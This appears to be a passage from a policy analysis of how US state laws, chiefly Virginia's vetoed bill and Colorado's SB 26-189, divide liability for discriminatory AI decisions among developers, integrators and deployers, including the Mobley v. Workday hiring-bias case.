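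BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* added the third role, the integrator, in June 2026. Integrators know what changes they made to a model but usually can't see directly how its developer built it or how deployers use the product. One of the paper's examples is a video-meeting company that adds another firm's model to its software to transcribe and summarise meetings. The paper lists no duties, unlike BSA's 2023 paper.

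BSA's description also understates what integrators know. An integrator chooses the model, decides what the product will do with it, and can test the whole product before selling it. If a general language model is bad at judging résumés, the company that sells it for that purpose is in a good position to find out. Recognising integrators improves on dividing duties between two roles, but only if the law gives integrators duties that match their control over the product.

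### Opposition and the veto

Consumer groups thought the bill too weak. EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Virginia senators on 16 February to oppose the bill unless the senators amended it. The groups wanted an outright ban on discriminatory AI tools, a right to sue, coverage of workers, narrower exemptions and no presumption of reasonable care.

Consumer Reports had taken the same position on 11 February. It wanted developers to test their products for unjustified unequal effects on protected groups, and not to sell those that failed. It also complained that developers of high-risk systems had only documentation duties. This was nearly right, because although the House committee had added a duty of care, a developer that met its documentation duties would have benefited from the presumption.

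Business groups thought the bill was too strict. On 19 February the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto it, arguing that legislators should first check whether existing law already covered the harms. The Chamber also objected that the bill gave small businesses no explicit relief. It did not, whereas Colorado had exempted small deployers from several duties. The Chamber added that 98% of small businesses used tools with some AI in them. However, very few of those tools would have met the "principal basis" test.

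In *Virginia AI bill critics claim economy is at risk, want Youngkin veto*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the bill "burdensome and unnecessary" and compared it to the European Union's approach.

The bill had passed both chambers only narrowly, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). Youngkin's reasons for the veto, given in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), were close to the Chamber's. He wrote that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and privacy, that a rigid framework could not keep up with AI, and that the bill would reduce jobs and investment in Virginia. He was especially concerned about small firms and startups without large compliance departments, but did not discuss how the bill divided duties between developers and deployers.

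BSA (2025) had sent legislators a letter about the bill on 24 January, written to the House Appropriations Committee four days later, and sent a third letter on 12 February. The day after the veto, Heather Curry, who directed its state advocacy, issued a statement for BSA (2025). Curry said the bill had "focused on the right set of issues" by setting guardrails for high-risk systems, and praised legislators for listening to stakeholders. Curry also thanked Youngkin for considering the bill carefully, and said the veto reflected a growing sense in both parties that policymakers should be cautious about regulating AI. The statement did not criticise the veto or ask legislators to try again.

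## Colorado's dispute over developer liability, 2025–2026

Until 2025, Colorado's argument over AI was mostly about which company had to document what. It then shifted to who should pay when a system discriminates, a question BSA's March 2023 paper had not addressed.

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Denver Democrat behind the 2024 Act, spent the following year trying to replace its most demanding parts. His regular-session bill, SB 25-318, failed in May 2025. Governor Jared Polis then called a special session for August, mainly about the state budget, and put AI on the agenda.

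### The August 2025 amendment

Rodriguez's new bill, SB 4, would have cut some of the 2024 Act's disclosures but exposed companies to more lawsuits. It relied on joint and several liability, a rule that lets an injured person collect the whole award from any one party at fault. In the first version, a developer could avoid this liability if it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and had neither intended nor been able to foresee it.

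On the Sunday of the session, Rodriguez proposed removing those safe harbours. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* listed three new conditions for holding a developer liable alongside the deployer:

- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- The deployer used it in a way that the developer intended or reasonably anticipated.
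- Data that the deployer supplied, using its own judgement, had not materially altered the output.

The conditions were joined by "or", so any one of them was enough. Suppose a bank retrained a loan tool on its own biased records and then used it for loans, as the developer intended. The first condition would have let a rejected applicant collect the whole award from the developer, even though the bank had introduced the bias. With "and", the amendment would have applied only when the customer bought a tool, left it unchanged and used it as intended.

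A court would decide each company's percentage of fault, and a company that paid more than its share could recover the excess from the other. Rodriguez said a developer could still avoid shared liability by proving it had done nothing wrong, but none of the three conditions provided for that.

### Rodriguez's question

At a committee hearing that Thursday, Rodriguez had said that deployers may not know everything about the systems they buy. He worried that people would sue deployers for bias that came from the developer. He asked Adams Price, board chair of the Colorado Technology Association, whether a developer should be liable if its AI caused harm when a customer used it unmodified and as intended.

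Price replied that "someone should have liability", but not both companies. He said that a developer has no relationship with the consumer and can't see how the customer uses the system, so it should not be jointly and severally liable.

This is BSA's argument about information and control, and Rodriguez had chosen the case where it helps developers least. If the customer changed nothing and followed the instructions, any fault in the model was there before the sale, like the laptop data in the loan example. If responsibility should go to the company with the information and control, the developer should bear much of it in this case, as BSA had suggested in 2021 for fixed models.

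Price's point about visibility still has some merit, because a tool that did well in the developer's tests can produce an unlawful result among one employer's applicants. But that is a reason to assign the developer little or no fault in such cases, rather than to exempt it from liability in every case.

The principle doesn't support joint and several liability either, because that rule can make a developer pay for the customer's mistakes as well as its own. The case for the rule is instead that if one company at fault can't pay, the other should bear the loss rather than the person who suffered the discrimination. BSA's four steps do not address who should bear the loss in that situation.

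The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Technology Association and TechNet led the business coalition against the amendment. They argued that it would discourage AI development in Colorado and encourage employers to outsource decisions to software vendors not covered by discrimination law. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation testified that developers and deployers both wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled.

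Some deployers were worried too. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer at the governor's Office of Information Technology, told the committee that the bill could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if its vendors misused AI. The state would be an obvious party to sue, since it can pay even when a small vendor can't.

### The collapse of SB 4

Rodriguez withdrew the amendment to keep negotiating, but opposition continued and the bill was likely to fail. On Monday he rewrote it so that it only delayed the 2024 Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that the Senate passed that version 32–2.

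Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the 2024 Act and SB 4, took her name off the bill. She said that tech companies had called liability a "non-starter" and "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make". Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber, replied that the changes would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system, increased legal risk for all businesses, and reduced opportunities for AI development.

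The testimony does not fully support Titone's charge. Beck accepted responsibility for what developers control, and Price accepted that someone should be liable. But tech leaders had also objected to the first version of SB 4, which protected developers that took reasonable steps against misuse, so they objected to more than the broad wording of Sunday's amendment.

### The 2026 law

Rodriguez and three co-sponsors tried again on 1 May 2026, when they introduced SB 26-189. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

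The law removes the 2024 Act's duty of care and its requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted. It also removes the presumption of reasonable care, which has no purpose without a duty of care, and the duties to report discrimination to the attorney general.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A tool that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The law also expressly protects employees and job applicants, whose position under Virginia's bill was unclear.

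Developers must give deployers:

- a statement of intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information that deployers need for their notices to consumers.

Developers must also announce material updates, keep records for three years and tell deployers if they withhold anything. The required disclosures do not include how the developer tested the tool, which both the 2024 Act and BSA's 2023 paper had included. An employer could therefore receive everything the law requires without learning whether anyone had checked the tool for bias.

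A company that sells or licenses a covered ADMT counts as a developer even if it did not build the underlying model. This rule closes much of the gap Virginia left when it dropped integrators. If that company changes what the model is for, it takes the original developer's place. A component supplier is not a developer if it does not know its component is in a covered tool.

Deployers must tell people that they use the technology, although a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and say how to get more information. The person can correct wrong data. A rejected applicant, for example, could correct a wrong employment date but could not demand a correction of the score itself. The person can also ask for human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer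 must have the training and authority to overrule the tool and may not default to its output. Small employers have no general exemption.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Who can be liable

Under the liability section, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision, and courts must divide liability between them according to their relative fault. The section creates no new right to sue, so a court may have to decide whether it makes a developer liable in its own right or only divides liability when an older law already makes the developer liable.

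A developer is liable under the section only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Because the list uses "or", a company that advertises a tool for choosing managers could not avoid liability merely by forbidding that use in the contract. Virginia's wording, "intended and contracted uses", would have made avoiding liability this way easier. A developer is not liable for a misuse that it could easily have foreseen but did not promote. Rodriguez's 2025 amendment would have covered such misuse.

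A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. An applicant wins $100,000 from an employer and the developer of its hiring tool, and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%.

| Situation | Joint and several liability | Relative fault under SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | The applicant can collect $100,000 from either. Once they settle up, the developer has paid $30,000 and the employer $70,000 | The developer pays $30,000 and the employer $70,000 |
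| The employer is insolvent | The developer pays $100,000 and has a claim for $70,000 that is probably worthless | The developer pays $30,000 and the applicant goes without $70,000 |
| The developer is insolvent | The employer pays $100,000 and probably can't recover $30,000 | The employer pays $70,000 and the applicant goes without $30,000 |
| The developer did not intend or promote the use | Depends on the statute. Under the 2025 amendment, the developer could still have owed $100,000 if it had reasonably anticipated the use | The developer pays nothing under the section, and the employer probably pays $100,000 |

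If both companies are solvent, the two rules lead to the same final split, although joint and several liability lets the applicant collect the full amount from one company. The rules differ mainly in who bears the loss when one company can't pay. The right-hand column applies only if no existing Colorado law makes the companies jointly liable. SB 26-189 does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves it where existing law permits it.

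The last row is less certain than the others because the statute does not specify what happens to the developer's 30% share when the developer no longer owes it. A court would most likely treat the employer as wholly at fault for a use that the developer never intended. If the court instead kept the employer's share at 70%, the applicant would lose $30,000. The applicant could object that the statute does not apportion liability to claimants unless existing law already does so.

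### Indemnity clauses

A developer with enough bargaining power could undo this division by contract. In the example, the developer might require the employer to reimburse it for any damages, so the employer would pay all $100,000. SB 26-189 voids such a clause if it protects a company from liability for its own part in the discrimination. The ban also applies to deployers, so a large employer can't shift its 70% to a small developer.

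A developer that gave the deployer the required documents can still rely on an indemnity for unintended uses. The developer would owe nothing under the new section in that case, so the indemnity would matter mainly for legal costs and claims under other laws. Companies can also still insure themselves.

Law firms treated the ban as one of the law's main practical changes. Holland & Knight (2026) thought it called for "immediate review of AI vendor contracts". Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* stressed the limits on developers' liability and noted that deployers remain independently liable for their own acts, including uses the developer did not intend.

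### BSA's letter of 5 May

BSA wrote to the Senate committee on the day it considered the bill. BSA welcomed "notable improvements", citing the removal of disclosures to the attorney general and the "streamlined developer disclosure requirements". It also said a single national law would be most effective, and asked for narrower definitions of six terms, including "developer", "deployer" and "materially influences".

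In its letter, BSA called a duty of care flexible and deeply rooted in tort law, and said it could promote responsible development, especially when paired with a list of steps that companies can take to meet it. The 2024 Act, which the bill was about to repeal, had roughly this structure, but BSA did not explicitly ask Colorado to keep it.

BSA objected mainly to the liability section, which it called "novel" and "unworkable". It argued that the section confused the roles of developer and deployer and risked making developers liable for decisions they could not see or control. BSA preferred a law that gave each company clear obligations based on its role and held it liable for failing to meet them.

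Both chambers amended the bill after the letter, but the version introduced on 1 May already allocated fault between developers and deployers (Colorado General Assembly, *SB26-189*, 2026). The enacted text addresses much of the objection by using relative fault and excluding unintended uses, so a developer that did not contribute to the discrimination should owe nothing. This is close to what Beck asked for in 2025.

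The law leaves developers with a cost, since a blameless developer may still have to go to court to establish that its share of liability is zero. It may also allow rejected applicants to bring claims against the developer. BSA's preference for a duty of care was consistent with accepting responsibility for design, but the enforcement rules it had backed would not have allowed those applicants to claim damages for a breach.

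Three consumer groups, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged Colorado in October to adopt stronger rules under the new law, SB 26-189. The law had removed the kind of presumption that EPIC criticised in Connecticut, but did not add the right to sue that EPIC wanted there.

### Rules and litigation before the start date

Colorado's attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft extended duties to "midstream developers", Byte Back (2026) reported, and set standards for material influence and human review. The office also asked how to divide responsibilities when deployers rely on tools that outside vendors operate (Ogletree Deakins), a question still open three years after BSA's paper.

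An interim draft of 6 October kept the start date of 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also complained at the hearing about the short timetable. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave the same start date in *A view from DC*.

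The repeal also takes effect on that date, so the 2024 Act's duties appear to have formally applied from 30 June 2026. However, Zweifel-Keegan described the old Act as "never implemented". The AI company xAI had sued over it in April, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal singled out the old Act by name, after Colorado had voted to replace it.

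### Mobley v. Workday

Colorado's liability section may be less novel than BSA suggested if older discrimination laws already reach software vendors. A federal case in California against Workday, a BSA member, is testing whether they do. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI recommendation system discriminated against job applicants by race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as an "agent" of employers, not that it was his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

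In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined Mobley, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025 let Mobley notify other older applicants about the age claim and invite them to join. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday is based in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

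These rulings show that a vendor can face a serious discrimination claim even without a law like Colorado's. They do not establish that Workday discriminated or was an agent. A refusal to dismiss means only that the claim could succeed if the plaintiff proves the facts, and a federal court in California does not decide how Colorado's laws apply to developers.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that each employer configures the features and decides whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also said there was no evidence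 that its AI had scored most of the group's members.

Workday added that the plaintiffs reported being rejected or hearing nothing from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature, and reported the same from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that a rejection came from the AI, but the comparison does not cover rejection rates, so the features could still have put older applicants at a disadvantage. If Lin accepts Workday's argument, applicants may have to pursue their claims separately, and few people can afford to do that over one job they did not get. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.
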